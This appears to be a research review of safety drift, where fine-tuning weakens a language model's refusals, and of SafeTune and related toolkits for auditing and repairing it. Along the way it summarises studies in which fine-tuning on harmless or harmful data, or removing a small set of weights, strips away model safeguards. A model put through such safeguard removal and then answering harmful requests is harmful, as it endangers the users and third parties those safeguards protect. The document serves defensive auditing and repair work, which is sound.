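# Auditing and repairing safety drift in fine-tuned language models with software libraries: scope, metrics and known limits

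## Why harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety

Safety drift is a change in a language model's safety behaviour caused by fine-tuning, the further training by which a company adapts a finished model to its own work. It can happen even when the training data is entirely harmless. After a bank trains a model on past loan decisions, or a clinic trains one on consultations, the model can start answering dangerous requests that it used to decline. Some software libraries now measure this loss of safety and try to reverse it. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such library, SafeTune, for developers who want to check a fine-tuned model before they release it.

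### From pretraining to deployment

A language model is a function that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers arranged in tables called matrices. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which makes the training text a little more probable. The gradient gives the direction of each step. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights.

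One of SafeTune's case studies, a clinical assistant, shows the stages of training. It started as Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about three billion weights. Meta first pretrained it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A model at this stage will continue almost any text, including a dangerous request.

Safety training comes next, and usually starts with worked examples of good answers before turning to human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without the second model. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable, and the rejected one less probable, relative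 to the starting model.

After safety training, the model refuses harmful requests, typically with a short apology. Its refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts it refuses. The reference model here is the safety-trained model that Meta released, and a developer measures drift against it.

Seth and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts together with the answers the model should give. Training makes these answers more probable by minimising the sum of −log p(answer | prompt) over all the pairs, where p is the model's probability for the answer. No term in the sum concerns harmful requests, so the objective does not require the model to keep refusing them.

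The drifted checkpoint, meaning the fine-tuned model before any repair, did about as well on medical exam questions as the reference model (50.6% against 52.5%), but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A test of medical knowledge alone would have given little warning of this drop. The drift arose during fine-tuning, after Meta had finished its work, so Meta's own safety tests could not have caught it. Seth and colleagues consider the developer who did the fine-tuning best placed to measure the change, because that developer has the new checkpoint, the training data and the reference model.

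Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, because it trains few parameters. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method, which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside each large one. For a frozen matrix W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, LoRA adds the product BA, multiplied by a fixed scaling factor, where B has 1,000 rows and r columns and A has r rows and 1,000 columns. With a rank r of 8, the developer trains 16,000 parameters instead of a million, or 1.6%. At the same rank, the share drops to 0.4% for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. B usually starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before, and the developer can add the scaled product to W after training, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes. Although the developer trains only 16,000 parameters, this merge can change all million entries of W.

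### The 2023 finding and its later history

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data is enough to cause safety drift. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on Alpaca and, separately, on Dolly. Both datasets are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. To test the models, they wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 acted as the judge and graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers graded 5.

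After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. With Dolly, the rates rose from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, was the same before and after fine-tuning, so it cannot explain the increases. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety further. Safety declined more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories.

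The same study also tested training data designed to remove a model's safeguards, which raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%, a far larger increase than Alpaca or Dolly caused. Fine-tuning providers can try to screen uploads for harmful material, but harmless data contains nothing for them to catch. However, a developer who has weakened a model by accident would want to find out. Qi and colleagues imagine a chatbot for high-school students whose developers trust the original safety training and never check whether it survived. They recommend auditing a model's safety after every fine-tune and not releasing it if it fails.

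Newer models still drift. In SafeTune's own trials, 15 of 16 combinations of model and training data ended with a lower average refusal rate than the reference model, though the size of the drop varied widely with the model and the data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused the 330 instructions from 2023 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, with LoRA. The flagged rate in the table below is the share of answers that the judge, here GPT-4o mini, labelled unsafe. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

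| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | Flagged rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The full fine-tunes have the highest flagged rates, but they also wrecked the model. A company that saw an MMLU score of 28% would not deploy the result. The last row is probably more worrying in practice, because the model kept nearly all of its general knowledge but gives unsafe answers about seven times as often as before.

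### Why the training has this effect

How much a change to the weights weakens refusal depends on its direction as well as its size. In an experiment in *Lost in Refusal* (2026), one harmless fine-tune raised the flagged rate in Korean by 14.1 percentage points. Two random changes to the weights, each as large as the fine-tune's in every module of the network, moved the rate by +0.3 and −0.3 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Refusal can weaken even when the model gets better at its task. A fine-tune on news summaries improved the summaries but still raised the Korean rate by 4.5 points. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) also argues against accidental damage. Chance overlap between the task and the safety weights would weaken refusal gradually, but experiments have found sharp drops within five training steps.

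Some explanations start from how little safety training changes a model. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that about 3% of the weights in Llama-2 chat models matter to refusal but not to general ability. Removing such weights raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 90% and left general ability mostly intact. Fine-tuning would easily overwrite so small a region by accident. *LoX* (2025) hypothesizes that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the few largest directions of the weight change made by safety training.

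The trouble is that Wei and colleagues also froze the critical weights and then fine-tuned the rest. The protection held only against small modifications. They suspect that the training built new routes around the old safeguard. Their test used deliberate attacks, so it may understate what freezing does against an accident, but overwriting of a few special weights cannot be the whole mechanism. (Whether a separate safety region exists at all is in dispute: Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found safety entangled with general ability.)

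A second explanation is that safety training can get most of its effect by making a few opening tokens of an answer more probable. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Making the pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, begin with an apology and a refusal reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The paper also found that safety-trained models differed most from their pretrained versions in the opening tokens. A fine-tune that teaches the model to open with a direct answer would therefore undo much of the effect of safety training.

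This explanation has been tested directly. Ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum, a set of dialogues to summarise, raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. When the fine-tuning was repeated with a penalty that mainly kept the first five tokens close to the reference model's probabilities, the rate reached only 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good (a score of 50.1 against 51.7). But the rate for Google's Gemma model barely rose on the same data even without the penalty, from 1.8% to 2.0%, and the explanation doesn't predict which models will drift. Safety training can also be made less shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

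If fine-tuning mostly damages the opening of a model's response, the model may still be able to recognise a harmful request. Guo and colleagues looked for that ability in the drifted model by checking which token it would produce if it stopped processing at each of its layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the signal for refusal words still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. Training on ten safety examples brought the flagged rate back to 0%, which is consistent with refusal being overridden rather than erased. The team also copied the final layer's state from the reference model into the drifted one and recovered 96.9% of the refusal words' lead. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next token, so the copy was almost bound to work.

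The choice of training examples also affects how much safety a model loses. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues in which 100 harmless examples, selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones, raised compliance with harmful requests above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Guo and colleagues did the reverse and selected the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. The flagged rate was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples, so careful selection reduced the drift but did not prevent it.

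Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights during training instead of comparing only the start and the end. They first trained one copy of the model on harmful answers and another by DPO on safety preferences. Subtracting the starting weights from the first copy gave a "danger direction", and subtracting them from the second gave a "safety direction". They then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca or Dolly and measured how far the weights moved along each direction. In all six pairings of three models with two datasets, movement along the danger direction kept growing, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero or went slightly negative.

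This result doesn't fit well with the idea that fine-tuning simply overwrites safety training, which should move the weights steadily backward along the safety direction. The test is imperfect, because the direction came from extra DPO on a model that already had safety training, not from the original safety training. The pattern may fit better with a hypothesis in *DataShield* (2026) that harmless fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general. If so, a copy trained to give harmful answers and a copy trained to give recipes would both learn to answer any request, and their weights would move partly the same way.

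Studies differ on when safety declines during fine-tuning. In Wang and colleagues' run with Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights went through most of their total change, then dropped below 1 as that change slowed. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports, by contrast, that safety across four models generally worsened in the first two epochs and improved later. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they started, and a smaller Qwen model ended safer. A checkpoint tested halfway through training could therefore seem either safer or less safe than the final model.

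## What an audit and repair library has to contain

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to prevent or reverse safety drift, but have mostly tested them under different conditions. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) counts 24 defences published within a year, over 60% of which were tested by their inventors on a combination of datasets that nobody else had used. A developer with a drifted model can't tell from the published results which defence to try, because one that looks stronger may only have been tested under easier conditions.

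The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two defences. Hossain and colleagues ran several defences on the same Llama-2 model, including Lisa, which alternates between task data and safety data during training. After harmless fine-tuning, the model failed to refuse up to 39% of harmful prompts with Lisa, against 12% to 25% with ordinary LoRA. When 30% of the training examples were harmful, Lisa did better than LoRA (18.6% against 38.5% on Alpaca).

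Seth and colleagues describe the same problem for repairs. They count more than thirty methods, and the inventors of each have typically tested it on their own drifted checkpoint, with their own code and judge. They think the field now needs common software more than another method. Ready-made software might also help people who have never heard of safety drift. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues write that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that fine-tuning has made their model less safe.

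### SafeTune's parts, from drift to release

SafeTune starts with a recipe for deliberately producing drifted checkpoints, so that researchers can test different repairs on the same drift. The recipe trains rank-16 LoRA matrices alongside the attention matrices, which a model uses to relate tokens to one another. Training lasts one epoch at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and only the model and the dataset vary. SafeTune records each checkpoint's severity, measured as the drop in mean refusal rate from the reference model. Developers who already have a drifted model can skip the recipe, because the library accepts any checkpoint.

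Identical settings don't make the fine-tunes equivalent, because one model may learn its task thoroughly in one epoch while another hardly learns it at all. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should instead tie each fine-tune to a specific capability goal, so that the settings are not arbitrary. Seth and colleagues accept that their results may change with longer training, full fine-tuning or a different rank.

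The scoring harness measures a model before and after repair. It runs seven safety benchmarks and capability anchors, which are ordinary task tests that show whether a repair has made the model less useful. In at least one case, a repair called SCRUB, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell to zero. Testing refusal alone would not have shown this damage.

Diagnosis tools examine the inside of a model without changing it. They look for neurons and circuits that contribute to refusal, and for a "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal activations that goes with declining a request. In SafeTune's demonstration, the tools found such a direction at layer 14 of a small Qwen model. Temporarily suppressing it reduced refusals on four harmful prompts from four to none. The direction clearly affected refusal in that model, although four prompts is a very small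 test.

The layers where a diagnosis locates refusal may not be the best ones to repair. In SafeTune's finance case study, the diagnosis located it mainly in the later layers. A strong correction there badly damaged the model's performance on its task, while a gentler correction in the early layers improved refusals without lowering the quality of the model's decisions.

The library keeps its repair methods in a registry. Each entry specifies whether the method acts after fine-tuning, during it or while the model runs, and the library applies it at that stage. A researcher can add a method by writing one class and registering it with one function call, and the harness then scores it the same way as the others. Steering methods are an exception for now. Developers have to construct them directly in Python, and the command line has no command for them.

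An intervention guide suggests which type of repair to try first, given what the developer has access to. The guide is based entirely on drift that Seth and colleagues induced themselves, so it may not suit a checkpoint inherited without training records. The final part of the library packages the repaired model as a numbered version that the developer can roll back, and blocks its release until it meets set safety thresholds. Developers can also filter the running model's inputs and outputs. The finance case study used such a filter, but the results don't separate its effect from that of the repair.

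### One calling pattern, four sets of requirements

A SafeTune user writes nearly the same code for every repair. To patch a model's weights, for example, the user loads the drifted checkpoint and two other models, constructs an object for the chosen method, calls `apply()` and passes the result to `evaluate()`. Another type of repair uses a different class and a different call in place of `apply()`, but the user still passes the result to `evaluate()`, so all repairs go through the same tests.

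The repairs differ much more in what they require than in how the code looks:

| Repair type | What the developer supplies | Call | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight patching (RECOVER) | The drifted checkpoint, a base model and a copy of that base with more safety training | `apply()` | A new checkpoint, in seconds |
| Constrained fine-tuning (HARDEN) | The reference model and the original fine-tuning data | `train()` | A new checkpoint, after hours of training |
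| Unlearning (UNLEARN) | The drifted checkpoint, examples to forget and examples to retain | `unlearn()` | A new checkpoint, after further training |
| Steering (STEER) | Any model, plus material for calibration, such as pairs of harmful and harmless prompts | `calibrate()` | A wrapper around the running model, with no new checkpoint |

These requirements often determine which repair method a developer can use. Someone who downloaded a fine-tuned model without its training data cannot repeat the fine-tune. Unlearning is possible only if the developer can write down examples of the harm. A steering repair works only while the wrapper is running, so an engineer who copied just the weights to another server would lose the repair.

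Weight patching needs the two extra models because it uses a safety vector, the difference between their weights. SafeTune's vector comes from training the reference model further with DPO on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences. A developer can easily supply the wrong pair. The paper's Python example uses Meta's instruction-tuned Llama as the base, but its command-line example uses the pretrained model's name. This is probably shorthand, but anyone who copied the command would subtract the wrong weights.

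Some constrained methods need safety examples in addition to the fine-tuning data. SafeGrad, for instance, adjusts the training gradients so that they conflict less with safety. *Lost in Refusal* applied it using 47 of the original model's refusals as the safety examples.

The repairs also start from different models, which makes their final scores hard to compare. Constrained fine-tuning starts from the reference model. Weight patching and unlearning start from the drifted checkpoint, whose mean refusal rate in SafeTune's trials was up to 64.5 percentage points lower. A higher score for constrained fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove it is the more powerful repair. Seth and colleagues compare each constrained run with an unprotected fine-tune of the same number of steps, which is a fairer test. They leave steering out of their comparisons of repaired weights.

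### Repeatable runs and faithful copies

SafeTune specifies the exact version of each package it depends on, such as PyTorch 2.8.0, because a changed default in one of them can change a model's answers. A fixed seed, 42, keeps random choices, such as the order of the training examples, the same in every run. With greedy decoding, the model always produces the most probable next token instead of sampling one at random. Seth and colleagues also chose a slower way of computing attention because it is more repeatable. A settings file can record a whole run so that another developer can repeat it. If two runs then differ, the cause should be whatever the developer deliberately changed.

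A result that is repeatable with one seed can still change with another. *Lost in Refusal* reports flagged rates in Korean of 19.2%, 15.5% and 18.9% after the same fine-tune with three different seeds. A developer who used only the second seed would always see the lowest figure. SafeTune's published results all come from one seed, so Seth and colleagues decline to rank methods with similar scores.

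How far others can check a team's results also depends on what the team publishes. Seth and colleagues release refusal rates but not the answers behind them, to avoid spreading harmful text. *Lost in Refusal* includes most of the models' answers and the judge's verdicts, and anyone can rebuild 77 of its tables from them without a GPU. Publishing the answers is riskier, but it lets other researchers score them again if the judge turns out to be faulty, which they can't do with refusal rates alone.

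Even a repeatable run can use the wrong version of a method. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) found that two popular unlearning benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, use different formulas for a method called negative preference optimisation (NPO), so NPO's scores on the two benchmarks come from different procedures.

Seth and colleagues checked SafeTune's versions of published methods against the original papers, and against the original code where they could get it. They record each correction, approximation and known deviation in the library's repository, so a developer can judge whether a bad score comes from the published method or only from SafeTune's version of it.

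Vaccine, a defence that makes a model's internal representations harder to disturb, shows why the record matters. In SafeTuneBed, developers apply Vaccine before the user's fine-tune to make the model more resistant. In SafeTune's sample code, Vaccine replaces the fine-tune and runs on the user's own training data. The strength setting is 0.1 in one and 2.0 in the other. The two libraries' "Vaccine" results therefore probably come from different procedures. Seth and colleagues also credit some of their best scores to "SafeGrad/Vaccine", although the two methods work differently and the accompanying table names only SafeGrad.

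### What the 118 entry points are

The SafeTune release has 118 entry points, meaning functions or classes that a developer can call. Of these, 78 are for the four types of repair: 27 for constrained fine-tuning, 26 for weight patching, 19 for steering and 6 for unlearning. The other 40 include 24 for evaluation, 10 for filtering a running model and 6 for diagnosis.

Even 78 overstates the number of distinct methods, because it includes variants and supporting code. The paper's overview, which is not a full list, names 64 repairs and includes LoX twice, as a weight patch and as a form of constrained fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues give results by name for only about fifteen.

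Including a method in the registry also doesn't show that it works. In SafeTune's trials, seven of the constrained methods, including Lisa, barely did better than unprotected fine-tuning. Poor settings or a coding error could explain this as easily as a poor method. Such a mistake is a less likely explanation for Lisa, because SafeTuneBed, a separate library, also found no advantage over ordinary LoRA in its test on harmless data.

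### The licence

Lexsi Labs develops SafeTune and publishes it under its own Source Available License, version 1.1. Anyone can read the code and use it free of charge for research, evaluation, education and audits. The licence forbids commercial exploitation and any use that weakens the safety of deployed models. Lexsi Labs sells commercial licences separately. A repaired checkpoint is also subject to the licence of the original model.

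These terms are awkward for many of the developers SafeTune is meant for. A bank could probably audit its loan model for free, but it would need to check the terms before putting a repaired model into a paid product. Seth and colleagues defend the restriction as a limit on misuse, since the same weight arithmetic and unlearning that restore safeguards could also remove them, but it can only deter people who respect licences. OpenUnlearning offers NPO and eight other unlearning algorithms under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

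### How SafeTune compares with other toolkits

Seth and colleagues compare SafeTune with six other tools. They conclude that SafeTune alone induces drift, hosts all four types of repair, scores every method by one protocol and supports deployment. The comparison leaves out SafeTuneBed and also its successor, TamperBench, a toolkit for testing whether a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights or internal activations. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, describe SafeTuneBed as an earlier version of their work. Adding both gives a different picture:

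| Toolkit | Induces drift with harmless data | Repairs or defences | One scoring protocol | Release gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTune | Yes, by a separate recipe | All four types | Yes | Yes |
| SafeTuneBed | Yes, with seven datasets | Before, during and after fine-tuning | Yes | None described |
| TamperBench | Yes, with full fine-tuning and LoRA | Before fine-tuning only | Yes | None described |
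| OpenUnlearning | No | Unlearning only | Yes | None described |

The claim holds as worded, because no other toolkit in the table has all four functions. But SafeTuneBed and TamperBench can also induce drift, and arguably do it better, because both include harmless fine-tunes that a user can launch from the toolkit. SafeTune's recipe is a set of instructions outside the installed library.

SafeTuneBed can also mix harmful examples into the training data at a chosen rate, which would interest a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data. Its published tests cover only Llama-2-7b-chat. The sample code for SafeTuneBed and SafeTune uses the same package name, `safetune`, so a developer who wanted both would probably need separate environments.

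TamperBench has broader tests, with 21 models in its main comparison. For each model and type of fine-tune or attack, it tries 40 combinations of settings to find the one that most damages safety while leaving the model usable. A fixed recipe such as SafeTune's could miss a worse result at a slightly different learning rate. TamperBench can also search for better settings for a defence, which made some defences more effective against a weak attack. It focuses on defences that a model's original developer applies before release, because the developer can't control what others do with the weights afterward. A clinic that found drift in its own fine-tune could measure the problem with TamperBench but would need another tool to repair it.

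OpenUnlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private facts or copyrighted text, not to restore refusals. It has nine algorithms, 16 metrics and three benchmarks, and it can test whether supposedly forgotten facts return after further training or quantization.

Dorna and colleagues also tested the metrics themselves, and a safety library could usefully do the same. They trained 30 models on a set of invented facts and 30 on similar material without those facts, then measured how well each metric separated the two groups. They used AUC, the chance that a metric ranks a random model from the first group above a random one from the second. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5. ROUGE, a common metric that measures how much an answer overlaps with the expected wording, got 0.79, so it would rank the wrong model higher in about a fifth of such pairs. Seth and colleagues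 report no comparable test of the mean refusal rate.

### Defects that users found

*Lost in Refusal* used SafeTune with four other toolkits and filed 26 reports of bugs and missing features. Ten concern SafeTune, 13 CircuitKIT (which looks for circuits inside models), two AuditKIT (which compares models statistically), and one CuratorKIT (which cleans training data).

SafeTune's most serious defect was that SafeGrad could silently fall back to plain fine-tuning, leaving developers to believe that an unprotected model was protected. The maintainers have fixed this, and it probably did not affect the published SafeGrad results, since those show SafeGrad having an effect. In SafeTune's trials on legal data, SafeGrad ended with a mean refusal rate of 93.6%, against 51.9% for the drifted model. In *Lost in Refusal*, it kept the Korean flagged rate 8.4 points below that of plain fine-tuning. But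 when a method scores no better than plain fine-tuning, it may be ineffective or it may never have switched on. A library should at least stop with an error when the safety term is inactive.

The team found four other errors in SafeTune's training code:

- The KL penalty, which grows as a model's output probabilities move away from the reference model's, included padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long. The maintainers have fixed this.
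- The code computed the same penalty at whatever numerical precision the model's outputs happened to have, which can be low. They have fixed this too.
- The code never reshuffled the batches of safety examples.
- After skipping a step, the code could reuse an out-of-date safety gradient.

SafeTune also lacked gradient accumulation, a way to build a large training batch from several small ones when memory is short. Its absence limits what a developer can run but doesn't make the results wrong.

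Two more errors affected scoring. SafeTune misinterpreted the verdicts of WildGuard, one of its judges, by counting every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer was harmless. This would inflate an attack success rate but need not affect a refusal rate, which only separates refusals from all other answers. SafeTune also counted an answer as a successful attack if the model reached its length limit while still reasoning. This would make a reasoning model with a short answer limit look less safe than it is.

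The last two reports concern data and diagnosis. In the first, the same file of test prompts appeared under more than one language code, so a test that seemed to cover several languages could have repeated the same prompts. In the second, a setting for choosing layers could pick a layer for a component that the code then dropped.

*Lost in Refusal* identifies only two of the 26 problems as able to change a result without warning: the SafeGrad fallback and an error in AuditKIT's significance test. That list seems too short, since the scoring errors and the duplicated file could do the same.

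The error in AuditKIT's bootstrap test could easily hide safety drift. A bootstrap test resamples the data many times to estimate how much a measured difference could vary by chance. To get a p-value, the program must first shift the resampled differences to centre on zero, as they would if fine-tuning had no effect. AuditKIT left them centred on the measured difference, so about half of them exceeded it and the p-value was near 0.5 whatever the size of the effect. A developer who relied on this p-value would have dismissed even a large loss of safety as noise.

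Lexsi Labs gave the *Lost in Refusal* team mentorship and computing credits, so the review was not fully independent, though the team still published the defects. The paper evaluates only one SafeTune repair, SafeGrad. Ten defect reports from such limited use suggest that the rest of the library contains undiscovered defects.

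## Deciding which changes the audit must detect

No single test can show whether a model is still safe after fine-tuning. The model may refuse fewer dangerous requests, but it may also give worse advice in its own field, lose its safeguards only in Portuguese, or refuse harmless questions. The developer has to name these possible changes before the audit starts, because a test for one will usually miss the others.

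### Lost refusals

To find lost refusals, a developer compares the refusal rates of the reference model and the fine-tuned one. Seth and colleagues did this for 16 model-dataset pairs, using SafeTune's one-epoch LoRA recipe. The table gives the percentage-point change in mean refusal rate, an unweighted average over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Reference score | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
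|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not run | not run |

Gemma trained on maths was the only fine-tune that did not score below its reference. The average drop was about 23 points.

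Neither the model nor the dataset alone is enough to predict the size of the drop. After training on code, Llama-3.2-3B lost 64.5 points, while Qwen3-4B lost only 0.3. But Llama-3.2-3B doesn't always lose the most, since it lost less than Llama-3.1-8B on medical data. Combining the average effects of the model and the dataset doesn't help much either. On the three datasets that all four models share, adding the two effects would predict a loss on code of 45 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 19 for Qwen3-4B, and both predictions would be off by nearly 20 points.

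Models fine-tuned on maths never lost more than 5.6 points, while those fine-tuned on Dolly, the set of everyday instructions, always lost at least 26. This gives a company that trains on maths some reason for optimism, but it should still run the test because each figure comes from a single run.

An audit should record the final score as well as the change, because the drop alone can be misleading. After its maths fine-tune, Llama-3.1-8B still had an average refusal rate of 77.5%, well above Qwen3-4B's 65.5% before any fine-tuning.

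Results for the same model in the same field can differ widely between studies. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on legal data, but the average success rate of three automated attacks rose only from 18.8% to 21.7%. Their percentages move in steps of 1.25 points, which would fit 80 prompts per attack, so the rise may amount to seven extra successes in 240 attempts. They trained on only 500 legal examples and tested with automated attacks, whereas Seth and colleagues sent mostly plain requests. Still, a lawyer who read only one of these studies could conclude that legal fine-tuning is nearly harmless or quite dangerous, depending on the study.

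### Harms in the model's own field

General benchmarks mostly contain requests that any chatbot should refuse, such as help with a crime, so they can miss failures in the work the model was fine-tuned to do. SafeTune's credit-risk model, for example, lost only 4 points on general benchmarks while failing badly on fair lending.

Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, looked for this kind of disagreement in 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes and controlled fine-tunes of open models, the latter compared with the originals. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes on general and field-specific safety tests. Models frequently improved on some tests while getting worse on others, so it would be hard to call many of them simply "safer" or "less safe" than before.

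A developer choosing between two medical fine-tunes from SafeTune by refusal rate would pick a different one depending on the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, a similar benchmark. The clinical assistant built on Llama-3.2-3B refused 57.5% on HarmBench and 81.5% on AdvBench. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because SafeTune judges AdvBench answers by matching their opening phrases. When test results differ this much, the developer should report them separately and give most weight to the tests closest to what users will ask. Khan and colleagues also want developers to retest fine-tuned models in the setting where people will use them.

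Some changes don't involve refusal, so testing a model on a list of dangerous requests would not reveal them. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a paper about selecting training data, reports that fine-tuning on code improved Python ability but raised scores on StereoSet, a test of stereotyped associations, under every standard selection method tested. Medical fine-tuning improved exam results, but every standard method lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Two of them, including random selection, also worsened results on BBQ, a test of social bias. The paper's own method made these losses much smaller but sacrificed some medical accuracy.

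Training on real customers' messages can also make a model leak personal data. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes chat models of up to 8 billion weights trained on 5,000 pairs of messages from a booking service. Clear refusals fell from an average of 42.6% to single digits. The drop was largest when the messages still contained personal details, and training on those messages also made the models leak more personal data. A company that trains on its own correspondence should therefore check whether the model will reveal a customer's details, even if its refusal rate looks fine.

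A comparison with the reference model also relies on the reference being good enough, which it may not be in medicine. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that even advanced models fall short on key measures of safety and trustworthiness in patient care. A medical fine-tune could therefore match its reference on every test and still be unfit for use with patients.

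### Losses in particular languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can lose its safeguards in one language and keep them in another. They generated 1,000 harmless prompts and answers in English and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six small models (0.6 to 4 billion weights) on each of the nine versions. They evaluated 357 models in total, counting repeats with different seeds and settings.

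The team tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful prompts, in English and in the language of the fine-tune, after native speakers had corrected the translations. The compliance rate in the table is the share of these prompts that a model went along with, so a higher number is worse. Each cell gives the rate before and after one epoch of fine-tuning.

| Model | Fine-tuned in | English prompts | Prompts in the fine-tuning language |
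|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | same as English |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | same as English |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | same as English |
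| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

The Hindi fine-tune of Llama became more compliant with harmful requests in English and less compliant in Hindi. Gemma got much worse in every combination. Qwen's rates all fell, but this may not be an improvement, because the model also answered fewer harmless requests. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it was breaking down.

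The larger Gemma-3-4B is probably the most worrying case for a company that tests only in English. Its compliance with harmful English prompts barely changed after English fine-tuning and generally fell after fine-tuning in other languages. But the version fine-tuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as the original model, an increase that an English-only audit could easily have missed.

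A test of general ability would not have given a reliable warning. Compliance rose in both Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, but scores on a short version of MMLU rose in the first and fell in the second. Measuring how far a model's internal activations have moved is also unreliable. In five of the six models, the English fine-tune moved them farthest from their starting point, but it often changed the compliance rate least.

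These numbers probably overstate the drift that a cautious developer would see, because the team chose a strong LoRA setting. With a gentler one, English fine-tuning raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance from 30.2% to 44.1% instead of 65.5%. The Irish results are also doubtful, because reviewers judged 17% of the sampled Irish training translations inaccurate. The main results are all for small models, but the team saw similar trends in a smaller trial on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

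*Lost in Refusal* recommends repeating the audit's safety tests in every language the model will serve, including those absent from the training data.

### Too many refusals, or no real answer

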